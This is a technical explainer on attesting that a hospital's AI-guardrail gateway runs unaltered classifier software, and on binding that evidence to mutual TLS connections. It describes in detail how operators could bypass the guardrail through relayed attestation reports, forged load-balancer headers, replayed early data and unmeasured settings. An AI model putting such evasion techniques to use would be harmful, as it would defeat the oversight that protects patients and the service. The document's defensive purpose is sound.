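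A client that has no suitable certificate must answer a CertificateRequest with an empty Certificate message. Rescorla lets the server either end the connection or continue without knowing who the client is. The server has the same choice if the client's certificate comes from an unknown CA. Some websites need this flexibility, for example to offer certificate login alongside passwords. If a service meant only for certified devices continues in either case, it lets in any client.

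The attestation tool Keylime had this fault in its registrar, which keeps the records of enrolled machines. According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-1709* (2026), an entry in its vulnerability database, the registrar used CERT_OPTIONAL instead of CERT_REQUIRED from version 7.12.0. Anyone who could reach the registrar's network port could list all the enrolled machines, read their public TPM keys, certificates and network addresses, and delete any of them. Private keys stayed inside the TPMs. GitLab gives the flaw a severity of 9.4 out of 10, and Red Hat's *CVE-2026-1709* also rates it critical. Versions 7.12.2 and 7.13.1 fix it.

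The hosting company keeps the same kind of record for its gateways. An attacker who deleted the records could cut every hospital off from the model service without touching any gateway.

Ordinary testing would not have exposed the fault, because machines with valid certificates still connected normally. A tester would find it only by trying to connect without a certificate and succeeding. The hosting company should run that test after every server change, and repeat it with an expired certificate, a revoked one and one from a different CA.

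### Load balancers and forwarded identities

Large services seldom let clients connect directly to the program that handles their requests. A load balancer accepts the connections, performs the handshake, decrypts the traffic and spreads the requests over many servers. The model service behind it never receives the gateway's signature, so it gets the gateway's identity from text that the load balancer adds to each request, usually in HTTP headers.

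*Resolving a Mutual TLS session resumption vulnerability* (Bullock, Mehra and Ghedini) lists the headers that Cloudflare, which runs a network in front of its customers' websites, can add to requests. They include the certificate's serial number, its hash, its expiry date, and whether it passed verification. The headers carry no signature from the device, so a client that can reach the model service without going through the load balancer can write them itself and claim to be any gateway. A client can do the same if the load balancer passes on headers that the client sent.

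The hosting company therefore has to configure the load balancer to delete any such headers that arrive from outside, and the model service to accept connections only from the load balancer. The most reliable way to enforce the second rule is a second mutual TLS connection between the two. The load balancer should forward the serial number or hash along with the verification result, so that the model service can do checks 5 and 6 itself.

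As a temporary fix for the Keylime flaw, Corgea's *Keylime Missing Authentication for Critical Function and Improper Authentication* suggests putting a proxy in front of the registrar that requires client certificates and forwards requests to an internal port. This also works only if nothing but the proxy can reach that port.

The hospital may have a similar device at its own end, because some organisations decrypt and inspect all outgoing traffic. An inspecting firewall cannot sign the handshake as the gateway, because the device key is in the gateway's TPM, so the connection fails until the hospital exempts that connection from inspection. Ending TLS early on either side also makes it harder to tie the gateway's evidence to the connection.

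### Resumed sessions

A full handshake requires a signature from each side and some extra traffic, so TLS has a shorter handshake for reconnecting. After the full handshake, the service may send the gateway a ticket, and both sides derive a pre-shared key from the resumption secret. When the gateway reconnects, it presents the ticket and proves that it has the key. Neither side sends a certificate or a CertificateVerify, and the service is not allowed to send a CertificateRequest during the resumed handshake, so it relies on the results of its previous checks on the gateway.

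Session resumption is a poor choice for the hospital gateway. The device key is in the TPM, but the pre-shared key is in ordinary memory, where an administrator with full rights can read it. The administrator can copy the ticket and its key to a cloned gateway, which can then connect without the TPM. A ticket lasts at most seven days, but each resumed connection can bring a new one. Rescorla notes that in principle this can continue indefinitely, and recommends limiting the total time based on the certificate's expiry, the chance of revocation and the time since the client last signed.

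TLS session resumption has twice caused security flaws at Cloudflare. Mehra's *mTLS client certificate revocation vulnerability with TLS Session Resumption* describes a bug that the company found in December 2022. Some clients with revoked certificates could resume their sessions, even where the customer had set a rule to block them.

Researchers at Paderborn University reported the more serious flaw on 23 January 2025. According to Bullock and colleagues, a researcher set up two sites on Cloudflare that both required client certificates, connected to the first with a valid certificate, and received a ticket from Cloudflare. The researcher then presented the ticket to the second site, changing the site name in the request to match. Cloudflare resumed the session and reported that the certificate had passed, although the second site had never checked it.

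The TLS library that Cloudflare used stores the client's certificate with the session and does not check it again on resumption. The library can keep the sessions of different sites apart, but Cloudflare had used that function incorrectly. Cloudflare finished turning off resumption for every customer with mutual TLS a little under 29 hours after the report. It found no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw. Customers who had added their own rule to check which CA issued the certificate were safe, which is a good reason for the model service to repeat that check behind the load balancer.

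The web server nginx allowed the same bypass as Cloudflare when several sites shared an address and port, according to CVELogic's *CVE-2025-23419* (2025). The hosting company could easily create those conditions, for example by running a trial service and the real one on the same machine. A trial customer with a certificate from a lax test CA could then resume a session on the service that hospitals use.

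The simplest protection is to issue no session tickets. A gateway would save little by resuming sessions, since it can keep one connection open all day and send every ward's questions through it.

### Early data

Resumption also makes early data possible. The client encrypts a request with the pre-shared key and sends it with ClientHello, which saves one round trip. The service has not yet contributed a random number, so nothing in the request depends on this connection. An attacker can therefore record the request and send it again, even without being able to read it.

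Servers can keep a list of recent requests and reject repeats, but a large service may not share that list across all its machines. Rescorla requires only that each server instance accept the same early data at most once, so with 40 instances, one recorded request could run up to 40 times. A repeated question about paracetamol costs the hospital a little money, but a repeat could do real harm if the model can place orders in the pharmacy system. The model may take seconds to answer, so the hosting company gains almost nothing from saving a round trip and should turn early data off.

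### Connections that stay open

The service normally checks the certificate only during the handshake, so a connection that lasts all day stays open even if the certificate expires. A connection opened at eight also continues after the hospital reports a theft at noon.

A TLS 1.3 server can ask for a client's certificate again later if the client offered this option in its ClientHello. An individual draft submitted to the IETF would also let either end send an updated certificate without closing the connection, but it is not a standard. The hosting company needs neither, because it can close a device's open connections whenever it revokes the device's certificate and close all others after an hour or so, which forces a new handshake with all six checks.

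### What possession of the key proves

A full handshake that passes all six checks shows that the program connected to the model service could use the private key of a gateway that the company enrolled and has not cancelled. If the key has never left the TPM, that gateway took part in the handshake. The handshake does not identify the program that used the TPM to sign.

The toxicologist's colleague who raised the classifier's blocking score can still connect, because the score is not in the 130 signed bytes. An administrator could even stop the classifier and run a small script that sends the wards' questions straight to the model. The TPM would sign for the script just as it does for the classifier. The script could also run on a clone at another site, which would send its 130 bytes over the hospital network to the real gateway for its TPM to sign.

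When the TPM creates the device key, the company can require that the chip use it only while the boot registers hold particular values. This would stop an administrator who boots a different operating system from using the key, but not one who changes the classifier's settings after boot. Each system update would also lock the gateway out until the company approves the new values. The model service needs a separate report, signed with the attestation key, to determine which classifier, weights and policy file the gateway has loaded.

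## What the evidence must contain

No standard lists what an AI gateway must put in its evidence, the signed report on the software it has loaded. The most general format is the Entity Attestation Token (EAT), a signed list of claims about a device. Lundblade, Mandyam and colleagues, in *The Entity Attestation Token (EAT)* (RFC 9711), define about twenty claims and make none of them mandatory, because a phone and a water meter have different things to report. They expect each industry to write a profile that specifies which claims and algorithms its devices use. The Open Compute Project's *OCP Profile for IETF Entity Attestation Token* does this for data centre hardware and requires only four claims: a nonce, the debug status, the measurements and an identifier for the profile.

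The hospital's gateway needs a longer list of claims because its operator may have a motive to alter the gateway. The list below adds the parts of an AI classifier to the claims that these documents define.

| Claim | Reason for it | What an attacker gains if it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware identity | Links the report to an enrolled device | Can send the report of another genuine machine |
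| Attestation key and its certificate chain | Shows that a real security chip signed the report | Can write a false report and sign it with any key |
| Firmware security version | Excludes chips with known flaws | Can use an old flaw to steal keys or fake measurements |
| Debug state | Shows whether somebody could read or change memory | Can load the certified classifier and rewrite it through a debugger |
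| Measurements of firmware, bootloader and kernel | These layers measure everything that loads after them | Can start a kernel that reports false hashes |
| Measurement of the classifier program | Identifies the code that makes the decision | Can run a program that approves every message |
| Measurement of the weights | Identifies the trained model | Can substitute a weaker or retrained model |
| Measurement of thresholds and policy files | Fixes what the classifier blocks | Can raise the blocking score until almost everything passes |
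| Software name and version | Helps the verifier find the right registry entry | Very little, because the hashes identify the software |
| Nonce | Shows that the chip signed the report after the request | Can replay a report from before a change |
| Binder | Ties the report to one TLS connection | Can forward a genuine machine's report over another connection |
| Time | Shows how old the measurements are | Can hide how long ago the machine last measured itself |

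### Identity and the signing key

Manufacturers usually give every unit of a product the same name. The Trusted Computing Group's *TCG Attestation Framework Part 2* (2026), a draft for public review, therefore distinguishes class identifiers, which match every unit of one type, from instance identifiers, which match a single unit. The gateway's evidence needs a class identifier so that one set of registry entries can cover all 10,000 gateways, and an instance identifier to find the hospital's own record. If a gateway has two graphics processors (GPUs) of the same model, their reports also need instance identifiers. Otherwise, an operator could send one GPU's report twice and run altered software on the other.

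EAT has a claim, the UEID, for a device number that is unique worldwide. Lundblade and colleagues require that this number never change, but they do not specify how well a device must protect it. The company should therefore identify the gateway by the attestation key it recorded at enrolment and use the UEID only to find the record faster.

A verifier with no such record needs the key's certificate. The OCP profile requires each device to send the certificate with its evidence, in an unsigned part of the message. An attacker could therefore replace it with another certificate for the same key, such as an older one with looser restrictions, but not with a certificate for a different key, because the signature would then fail. Lundblade and colleagues require the signed part to identify the key whenever the certificate contains more than the key.

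### Five debug levels

EAT distinguishes five debug levels: enabled, disabled, disabled since boot, disabled permanently (which still allows debugging by the manufacturer), and disabled fully and permanently. Plain "disabled" is too weak for the gateway because an administrator could turn debugging on, change the blocking score in memory, turn debugging off again and truthfully report "disabled". The company should require at least "disabled since boot".

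The definition covers privileged software that can inspect or modify other programs' memory, as well as test connectors on the circuit board. On an ordinary Linux gateway, an administrator with full rights can attach a debugger to the classifier, so on a strict reading the vendor should report "enabled". To report a higher level, the vendor has to prevent administrators from attaching debuggers or run the classifier in a TEE.

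Each part of the machine also has to report its own debug status. A verifier must not assume that debugging is off in the GPU because the main processor reports it off. The encoding can also be wrong. An example in the OCP profile labels debug status 2 as "disabled", but in RFC 9711 the value 2 means "disabled since boot" and 1 means "disabled".

### Names, manifests and dates

The software name in an EAT is free text. An administrator who can edit it could label version 4.2 of the classifier as 4.3, so the company should work out the version from the hash and treat any mismatch with the name as a warning. Firmware also has a security version number, which the maker raises when it fixes a security flaw. The company can set a minimum for this number without knowing every release by name.

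Lundblade and colleagues also distinguish manifests, in which the software's maker describes what it shipped, from measurements, which the device produces by inspecting the software actually present. An administrator could leave the certified manifest in place and modify the program beside it, so a manifest cannot replace a measurement.

A nonce must contain at least 64 random bits under RFC 9711. If 10,000 gateways each send evidence once an hour for ten years, they use about 876 million nonces, and the chance that any two 64-bit nonces match is about 2 per cent. To exploit a match, an attacker would also need to have recorded the right gateway's answer to the first nonce of the pair, so the risk is small. A 16-byte nonce makes it negligible and is only 8 bytes longer.

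The nonce and EAT's timestamp show how recent the report is, but not how old the boot measurements in it are. The uptime claim dates those measurements by giving the number of seconds since the last boot. If the gateway has been up for 200 days, the company knows that its boot measurements are 200 days old and can ask for a restart.

### One value for many files

The gateway loads five things that matter here: firmware, kernel, classifier program, weights and policy file. (A real machine also measures a bootloader and a good deal else.) Let h₁ to h₅ be their hashes in that order. Under the TPM's extend rule, the register starts at M(0) = 0 and each load sets it to M(i) = H(M(i−1) ‖ h(i)):

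| Step | What loads | Register afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Firmware | M₁ = H(0 ‖ h₁) |
| 2 | Kernel | M₂ = H(M₁ ‖ h₂) |
| 3 | Classifier program | M₃ = H(M₂ ‖ h₃) |
| 4 | Weights | M₄ = H(M₃ ‖ h₄) |
| 5 | Policy file | M₅ = H(M₄ ‖ h₅) |

If somebody raises the blocking score, the policy file's hash changes to h₅′ and the register ends at H(M₄ ‖ h₅′) instead of M₅. A modified kernel changes M₂, and therefore M₃, M₄ and M₅, even though the later files are unchanged. Loading the policy before the weights also changes the final value, to H(H(M₃ ‖ h₅) ‖ h₄), even though the gateway has loaded the same five files.

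Once the register holds M₅′, the value after the altered policy, the administrator cannot restore it to M₅. They would have to find a value x for which H(M₅′ ‖ x) = M₅, and nobody knows a practical way to do that.

The verifier cannot tell from a wrong end value which file changed, so the gateway also sends an event log of the five hashes with the signed register. The verifier recomputes the end value from the log and checks that it matches the signed value. The log needs no signature of its own. If an administrator replaces h₅′ in the log with the certified h₅, the verifier computes M₅, which does not match the M₅′ that the chip signed.

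The log also saves work. If the company accepts three firmware versions, four kernels, two classifier programs, two sets of weights and five policy files, there are 3 × 4 × 2 × 2 × 5 = 240 possible end values but only 16 individual hashes. The verifier can check the firmware and kernel one at a time, and the program, weights and policy as a set, since a certifier tests them together. With a log, the verifier can also handle software that starts in parallel, where the order can differ harmlessly from one boot to the next.

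Something on the gateway has to calculate h₄ and h₅. The firmware of an ordinary server measures only the boot files. Linux can measure later files with its Integrity Measurement Architecture, which hashes files as programs open them and extends a TPM register with the hashes. The engineer has to choose the measurement policy carefully, because one built-in policy, "tcb", covers every program that starts but only those data files that the root account opens. If the classifier runs under its own account, as good practice recommends, that policy misses the weights.

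### The time it takes to hash the weights

A classifier with 8 billion 16-bit parameters has 16 GB of weights. One processor core with built-in SHA-256 instructions can hash about 2 GB per second, so hashing the weights takes about 8 seconds. The policy file is a few kilobytes and takes microseconds. The gateway does this once, when it loads the classifier. Afterwards the TPM handles only the 32-byte result, so the gateway does not repeat the hashing for each message or connection.

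Hashing time grows with the size of the model. At the same speed, hashing a model with 397 billion parameters at 8 bits each, the size NVIDIA used for the tests described below, would take about 200 seconds. Dividing the weights into blocks and hashing them in parallel is faster. Eight cores can hash sixteen 1 GB blocks in about one second, and a final hash over the sixteen results gives a single value. This value differs from an ordinary SHA-256 of the whole file, so the registry and the gateway must use the same block size. The disk must also supply data fast enough, but the gateway has to read the file anyway.

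The hash must cover the copy of the weights that the classifier uses. If a program hashes the file on disk and the classifier then reads the file again, an administrator can swap the file in between. The loader should read the weights into memory, hash that copy and pass it to the classifier. Some software also converts weights as it loads them, for example from 16 bits to 4 to save memory. A hash of the file doesn't cover the converted weights, so the conversion settings must be among the measured files.

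### Five formats compared

The chips in a gateway do not produce EATs. Each has its own format, which its maker fixed for its own purposes.

| | TPM quote | AMD SEV-SNP report | Intel TDX quote | NVIDIA GPU report | EAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measures | A hash over selected registers | The virtual machine's memory at launch | Memory at launch, plus four registers that software extends later | GPU firmware and settings | Whatever the profile requires |
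| Device identity | The attestation key | A 64-byte chip identifier and the key's certificate | The processor's certificate | A certificate for a key built into the GPU | UEID |
| Firmware version | The TPM's own | Several, including the processor's microcode | The patch level of the TDX software | Driver and firmware | In the measurements |
| Room for a nonce and binder | One field that holds a hash | 64 bytes | 64 bytes | 32 bytes | One or more nonces of up to 64 bytes |
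| Time | Powered-on time and restart counts | None | None | None | Timestamp, uptime and boot count |

#### TPM quotes

A TPM quote contains only a hash of the registers that the verifier selected, so the gateway has to send the register values and the event log separately. The quote also has no debug field, because a TPM cannot observe what the main processor is doing. The advantage of a TPM is that its registers can record anything the kernel measures, including the weights and policy file.

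#### AMD

The AMD report describes a virtual machine in a TEE. AMD's January 2025 specification defines the measurement as one calculated at launch. The report has no register that software can extend later, so it does not cover weights that the virtual machine reads from a disk after it starts. A vendor can cover these weights by including a hash of the whole disk image in the launch measurement, with a kernel that refuses any disk block that does not match that hash. Alternatively, measured software inside the virtual machine can hash the later files and place the result in the 64-byte field. That field also has to hold the nonce and the binder, so the software would put one hash of all three there.

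Several of the fields need a check that is easy to forget:

- The machine's host software can ask the chip for a report as well. The chip marks such a report by setting the field for the requester's privilege level to its maximum value, and fills the 64-byte field with zeros.
- An operator can set the chip not to sign, in which case it writes zeros where the signature should be.
- The host chooses the firmware version that the report declares. The chip accepts an older version than the one installed but never a newer one, so a lie makes the machine look worse.
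- A bit in the guest policy allows debugging, as Edgeless Systems, a confidential computing vendor, explains in its documentation. AMD's list of commands includes one to decrypt the virtual machine's memory for debugging and another to encrypt data into it. The verifier should reject any report with this bit set.

AMD SEV-SNP ties the signing key to the firmware more closely than most designs do. According to Edgeless Systems, the chip derives the key from its own secret and the versions of its bootloader, secure operating system, SEV-SNP firmware and microcode. AMD issues a separate certificate for each combination of versions, so a verifier who checks the certificate learns the patch level from the signature as well as from the report.

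#### Intel

Intel's TDX suits a classifier better because it has four registers that software can extend while the virtual machine runs. The cloud vendor Phala's documentation, *attestation fields*, assigns three of them to the boot chain and the fourth to the application. The gateway could extend the fourth with the hashes of the classifier program, weights and policy file, so that a hardware register records the last three steps of the chain above. As with AMD, the verifier must check a debug bit, which is among the virtual machine's attributes.

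#### NVIDIA

If the classifier runs on a GPU, the processor's report covers only part of the machine. NVIDIA fuses a private key into each of its Blackwell GPUs at the factory. Its verification service checks the GPU's report, together with measurements from AMD's or Intel's TEE, against a manifest of known-good values. The GPU's report covers only its own firmware and settings, so the hash of the weights has to come from the processor's side. NVIDIA says the check usually happens once, at startup, so a company that wants fresh evidence at every connection has to arrange additional checks.

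Running in this protected mode reduced output per GPU by 1.0 to 7.5 per cent in NVIDIA's own tests, depending on the number of simultaneous requests and the length of the text. No independent group appears to have repeated the tests on the same hardware, but even 7.5 per cent is a modest loss to accept for a guardrail.

#### Putting the reports together

The gateway must not send the processor's and GPU's reports as two unlinked messages. Lundblade and colleagues warn that an attacker could then replace a faulty part's report with a good one from another device. They recommend nesting one signed token inside the other, so that the outer signature covers the inner report.

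EAT works well as this outer layer. The IETF draft *TDX EAT profile* (2024) turns the fields of an Intel quote into EAT claims, writing the 48-byte launch measurement, for example, as 96 characters. With a common format, the verifier doesn't need a separate parser for each of the four chip formats, but the original signature must be sent with the translated values. If a program on the gateway only copies the values into a token and signs it with its own key, the verifier is trusting that program instead of the chip.

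The minimum evidence for the hospital is a TPM quote with an event log, which most servers can already produce. If the company expects the hospital's administrators to interfere, a gateway with Intel TDX is worth the extra cost because it measures the same files and also keeps administrators out of the classifier's memory.

### Inputs that escape measurement

A hash covers only the data someone chose to include. The early measurements in the chain, those of firmware and kernels, are usually sound because server makers have made them for years. The gaps are later in the chain, nearer the classifier, where the files are newer and change more often.

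The simplest case is a setting outside the policy file. Many programs let an administrator override values on the command line or through an environment variable. If the classifier accepts its blocking score that way, the toxicologist's colleague can raise it without changing any hash. The vendor should remove such overrides or measure them too.

A gateway should measure its guardrail prompts in the same chain as its software and model weights. Prompts are easy to overlook, but some guardrails are general language models that receive written instructions listing what to block. Changing "block" to "flag" in those instructions can matter as much as replacing the weights. Bicakci, writing about AI-assisted scoring of grant applications, measures the scoring rules and prompt template together with the software and weights.

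Nobody can approve the messages from the wards in advance. The equivalent in Bicakci's design is the grant application, which is recorded separately. The software inside the TEE hashes the complete prompt and the model's output, then signs both hashes together with the measurement. An auditor can later confirm that the approved model received this text and produced this answer. The hospital could keep such a record for each message, but anyone who holds the hash of a short question, such as "Is the patient in bed 4 HIV positive?", can hash likely questions until one matches. The gateway should therefore mix a secret random value into each hash.

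Files that load later may include a list of blocked phrases that the vendor updates every hour, or an adapter, which is a small file of extra weights that changes how a model behaves. They may also include the tokenizer, which splits text into the units a model reads and can alter the result. If the classifier opens any of these files after the gateway has produced its evidence, the report does not cover them. The loader can extend the register with each new file before the classifier reads it, and the company then sees the new hash in the next report.

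Remote models are the largest gap in the evidence. Suppose the classifier sends difficult messages to a bigger model in the vendor's cloud. The gateway can measure the address it calls, but not the software that answers there. The vendor could replace the model, or the hospital could redirect the address to a server that approves everything. The remote service should attest itself, and the gateway can include that evidence in its own. Otherwise the company has to treat the remote model's answers as unattested.

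### How model signing helps

A software publisher signs a model much as it signs any other release. It lists every file in the model with its hash and signs the list. A program that loads the model checks the signature and compares each file's hash with the one listed. This catches a corrupted download, a missing tokenizer or weights that an attacker changed on a file server.

*From Trust Assumptions to Trust Evidence* (Trzupek, 2026), a slide deck on medical devices, combines signing with measured boot. Trzupek is an executive at DigiCert, which sells such a service, so the deck is partly a sales pitch. His example is an MRI scanner that runs a diagnostic model. The scanner is already in service, and the regulator cleared it in a fixed configuration. Its TPM records the boot chain up to the application. The operator verifies the model's weights with SHA-256 and Cosign, an open-source signing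 tool, and keeps them encrypted. A key service releases the decryption key only after the device passes attestation.

A signature check is useful to the hosting company only if it can verify that the check took place. An administrator could remove the check from the loader or replace the publisher's public key with another. The gateway therefore has to measure the loader and the public key, as well as the files. This leaves the vendor a choice between two designs:

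| | Measure the file itself | Measure the signer's public key and the loader |
|---|---|---|
| What the company learns | Exactly which file loaded | That the loader accepts only files signed with this key |
| Effect of an update | New hash for the registry | No change |
| Main risk | Registry falls behind the updates | An operator loads an old signed file with known gaps |
| Good use | Weights, program, thresholds | Hourly phrase lists |

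The right-hand design needs a version number inside the signed file and a loader that rejects any version lower than the last one it accepted. The gateway should keep the last accepted number in a TPM counter, which can only increase, because an administrator could reset a number stored on disk. The company still trusts the signer to approve every future file, so this design is unsuitable for anything a certifier is supposed to test.

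Trzupek notes that the industry has formats for publishing the expected measurements of firmware, but none yet for weights and adapters. For now, the classifier's vendor and the hosting company will have to agree on their own format.

### What the evidence gives away

Evidence that identifies a machine to the hosting company also identifies it to anyone else who receives it. Reports from the hospital's gateway can reveal which services the hospital uses and when it upgrades. The privacy problem is worse when a classifier runs on a nurse's phone, because a stable identifier then lets recipients track the nurse.

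Lundblade and colleagues advise a device to derive a separate identifier for each company it deals with, by hashing its main identifier together with the company's, so that two companies cannot match their records. The method is weak when the main identifier is predictable. One type of UEID is based on a network card's address, whose first half often identifies the manufacturer. That leaves about 16.8 million possibilities for the second half, and an ordinary computer can try them all within seconds. The device should therefore include a secret random value in the hash.

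A derived number does not hide which machine sent a report if the signature reveals it. Every report from one attestation key carries the same public key, so two companies can compare public keys and link their reports to the same machine. The gateway can prevent this by creating a separate attestation key in its TPM for each company, so that only the CA that certifies the keys can link them. TPMs can go further with direct anonymous attestation, in which the chip proves that it belongs to a group of genuine chips without showing which one it is. Full anonymity does not suit the hospital's gateway, because the hosting company needs to know which device holds which licence, but it may suit a free classifier on phones.

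Processor makers' own formats give an operator some control over whether a report identifies the chip. AMD lets the machine's operator replace the chip identifier in the report with zeros. This does little by itself, because the usual signing key and its certificate are unique to the chip. According to *The Definitive SEV Guest API Documentation*, part of the Linux kernel documentation, the virtual machine can instead ask for a signature from a loaded key that comes from AMD's key service. AMD supplies such keys to cloud providers, so the signature then identifies the provider rather than one processor. An operator who wants to hide the chip has to use the loaded key and also blank the identifier.

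Intel encrypts the processor's identifier when a machine requests a certificate, to hide it from anyone who sees the request in transit. The returned certificate is still specific to that processor, so companies that receive the processor's reports can link them by comparing certificates.

Smaller fields can identify a device too. RFC 9711 defines an optional boot seed, which stays the same until the next restart and so links all reports made before then. A nonce should be purely random, and Lundblade and colleagues warn against choosing one that corresponds to a user's login name. Less obviously, the event log can identify a device, because a list of several hundred hashes that includes those of an unusual driver or an old library may match only one machine in the world.

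The simplest protection is to send the full evidence to as few parties as possible. Under the passport model, only the verifier receives the identifiers and the event log, and it can remove or replace the identifying claims before it signs the result. Because the verifier still receives all the evidence, the hospital should ask how long the verifier keeps it and who else can read it.

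## Tying the evidence to the connection

By this stage the model service has a device certificate from the handshake and a signed report on the gateway's software. Both can be genuine and still come from different machines, so the service must also check that the report came from the machine at the other end of the connection.

### Borrowing another machine's report

Suppose the hospital has two licensed gateways. The one in the main building runs the certified classifier as delivered. On the one in the emergency department, somebody has raised the blocking score. The altered gateway could pass the software check as follows:

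1. It opens a mutual TLS connection with its own device certificate, which passes all six checks.
2. The model service sends a nonce and asks for evidence.
3. The altered gateway forwards the nonce over the hospital network to the unaltered one.
4. The unaltered gateway's TPM signs its registers together with the nonce.
5. The altered gateway sends this quote and the matching event log to the service.
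6. The service finds a genuine signature, certified hashes and the right nonce, and opens the model to the altered gateway.

This is a relay attack. The nonce doesn't help, because the report really is fresh.

The company can stop this version with its own records. If each device record links the device certificate to one attestation key, the service detects at step 6 that the emergency department's certificate came with the main building's attestation key. This comparison takes almost no work, and the company should always make it.

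The administrator can bypass this check by getting both signatures from the unaltered gateway's TPM. A laptop opens the connection and has that TPM sign the handshake, then forwards the nonce to it and gets a quote. The certificate, the attestation key and the record all match, but the connection ends on a laptop that runs no classifier.

To catch the laptop, the evidence has to include a binder, a value unique to this connection. Engineers disagree about what the binder should contain, and participants in the IETF's SEAT (Secure Evidence and Attestation Transport) working group have written competing drafts.

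### Before, during or after the handshake

A machine can produce its evidence at three different times:

| | Before the handshake | During the handshake | After the handshake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | Intel's RA-TLS | IETF drafts on attestation in TLS | Exported authenticators (RFC 9261) |
| Where the evidence travels | Inside the certificate | In an extension sent alongside the certificate | In a further certificate message over the open connection |
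| What it can cover | The TLS key | The TLS key and the messages so far | The TLS key and a secret from the completed handshake |
| What has to change | How the machine makes and checks certificates | The TLS library | The application, and the TLS library if it lacks exported authenticators |

*PRA-TLS* (Sasaki, Ishikawa et al., 2026) explains that RA-TLS puts the attestation report in an extension field of a standard X.509 certificate. The machine generates a TLS key inside a TEE, obtains a signed report that covers the key, and usually signs the certificate itself. Existing TLS libraries can carry such a certificate without changes. The drawback is that the machine presents the same evidence at every connection until it makes a new certificate. *Insights from Formal Analysis of Attested TLS Protocols* (Sardar, 2025) distinguishes these self-issued certificates from those that a CA issues,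 for example after checking evidence in a signing request.

Evidence made during the handshake can be fresh for each connection because the other side first supplies a random value. Exported authenticators, which the IETF standardised in 2022, let either end ask the other to authenticate at any time after the handshake. The reply contains Certificate, CertificateVerify and Finished messages, and the application delivers it over the existing connection.

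### Diversion attacks

Muhammad Usama Sardar, a researcher at TU Dresden, described two attacks on attested TLS in a message to the IETF's TLS mailing list in February 2025. Both exploit protocols that use evidence in place of an ordinary certificate. In his example, a customer wants to connect to a bank's website. The evidence shows that the computer at the other end runs the expected software on the expected kind of hardware, but not that it belongs to the bank, so an attacker can divert the connection to any machine that runs the same software.

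The other attack needs one compromised machine anywhere in the world whose attestation certificate nobody has revoked. With that machine's attestation key, the attacker can sign whatever measurements the customer expects while running different software.

Sardar, Moustafa and Aura (2026) found in *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* that both Intel's RA-TLS and the IETF's original in-handshake draft allowed diversion. Their models use ProVerif, a program that takes a formal description of a protocol and searches for a sequence of attacker's moves that breaks a stated property. The attacker can read, alter and send any message, but the cryptography is assumed to be unbreakable. Any attack ProVerif finds is therefore a flaw in the protocol's design, which stronger algorithms would not fix.

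The remedy is to require a certificate as well as the evidence, so that an attacker has to break into one particular machine instead of any machine. Mutual TLS already gives the hosting company this protection. If the company dropped device certificates and admitted every client with good evidence, a hospital with no licence could install the certified classifier and connect.

### Seven binders that failed

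Requiring a certificate does not stop relay attacks. In *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful*, Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues (2026) tested seven binders for evidence sent during the handshake, in a model where they had already fixed the diversion attacks. Using ProVerif, they found an attack on every binder.

The researchers tested seven binders built from four values: the random number in the client's first message, a separate nonce that the client sends for attestation, the "early exporter" (which TLS derives from the client's first message), and the server's public key. Four of the binders use one value each, and the other three use combinations. Several real products combined the nonce with the public key. Version 06 of the original IETF draft used those two and the early exporter.

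Evidence that covers only a reusable signing key does not depend on the key share that the server generates for this connection. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how an attacker can exploit this. The attacker obtains a copy of the private key, and a client connects to the attacker by mistake. The attacker generates a new key share, signs the handshake with the copied key, and gets evidence for that key from the genuine machine, with the client's nonce if necessary. The client sees a valid signature and valid evidence. Because the attacker knows the encryption keys, it can read the client's request, forward it to the genuine service and return the real answer without the client noticing.

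The need for a copied key is an important limit on the relay attack. The title of CVE-2026-33697, the public record of the flaw, refers to relay attacks "via extracted ephemeral TLS keys". Sardar and colleagues point out that the flaw's severity score, 7.5 out of 10, equals that of Heartbleed, the OpenSSL flaw of 2014. The comparison makes the relay attack sound easier than it is, because anyone on the internet could exploit Heartbleed without stealing a key first. But protecting against a leaked TLS key is one of the main reasons for adding attestation to TLS. Sardar and colleagues also note that an attacker might not have to extract the key if the machine generated it from poor random numbers. A flaw in AMD's Zen 5 processors, CVE-2025-62626, could cause them to return insufficiently random values while reporting success.

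Sardar and colleagues disclosed the problem to a vendor on 7 October 2025, and the CVE appeared on 26 March 2026. The position in September 2026, by their account, was as follows:

| Product | Published findings | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Cocos AI | One advisory in March (severity 7.8) and two in August (9.1 each) | Not among the implementations they list as still vulnerable |
| Implementation adopted by the Confidential Computing Consortium's attestation group | Declared vulnerable on 17 July | Archived on 22 July |
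| Edgeless Systems Contrast | Relay advisory on 29 July (7.4); a critical one on 24 August about undetected software image substitutions | Still vulnerable |
| Privasys | Seven advisories on 3 and 6 September (6.3 to 7.4) | Rust and Go versions archived on 4 September; Privasys moved to evidence after the handshake |
| Meta's AI | No advisory listed | Still vulnerable |

A buyer should ask Edgeless Systems and Meta for the current position, since both may have changed their products since September.

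One of the August advisories for Cocos AI describes a simpler mistake. On AMD machines, its verifier could accept evidence in which the binder field was empty or missing. A binder gives no protection if the verifier accepts evidence without one. The hosting company should therefore test its service with an empty binder, a binder from another connection and no binder, just as it tests for missing certificates.

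### Whether the binder needs a secret

Sardar and colleagues conclude that a binder must include a secret that only the two ends of the connection share. The seven failed binders contained only public or reusable values. A secret from the key exchange depends on both sides' temporary private keys, so a genuine machine that took no part in the exchange would compute a different value. They want the evidence tied to the keys that encrypt application data, and doubt that sending evidence during the handshake is enough to do this.

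Sheffer, Mihalcea and colleagues (2026), in *Using Attestation in Transport Layer Security (TLS) and Datagram Transport Layer Security*, disagree. Their draft of 5 August 2026 replaces the older in-handshake design, which its authors withdrew in July. The new binder for a client is, in outline:

base = Expand(0, "attestation base", H(ClientHello … ServerHello))

binder = Expand(base, "attestation", H(client's public key))

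Expand is a derivation function that TLS already uses, and H is the hash function as before. The server's binder has the same form with the server's public key. Nothing in the calculation is secret, but ClientHello and ServerHello include both sides' random numbers and key shares, so neither side can choose the result alone and every connection gives a different one. Sheffer and colleagues argue that this prevents relay as effectively as a shared secret would.

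In the attack that Gu and colleagues describe, the attacker's key share differs from the genuine machine's, so the two binders would also differ and the client would reject the evidence. The ProVerif results for the seven older binders do not establish whether the new binder is secure, because none of those binders included the server's key share. Sardar and colleagues maintain that the new binder still fails because it lacks a secret. Sheffer and colleagues acknowledge that their design still needs formal validation.

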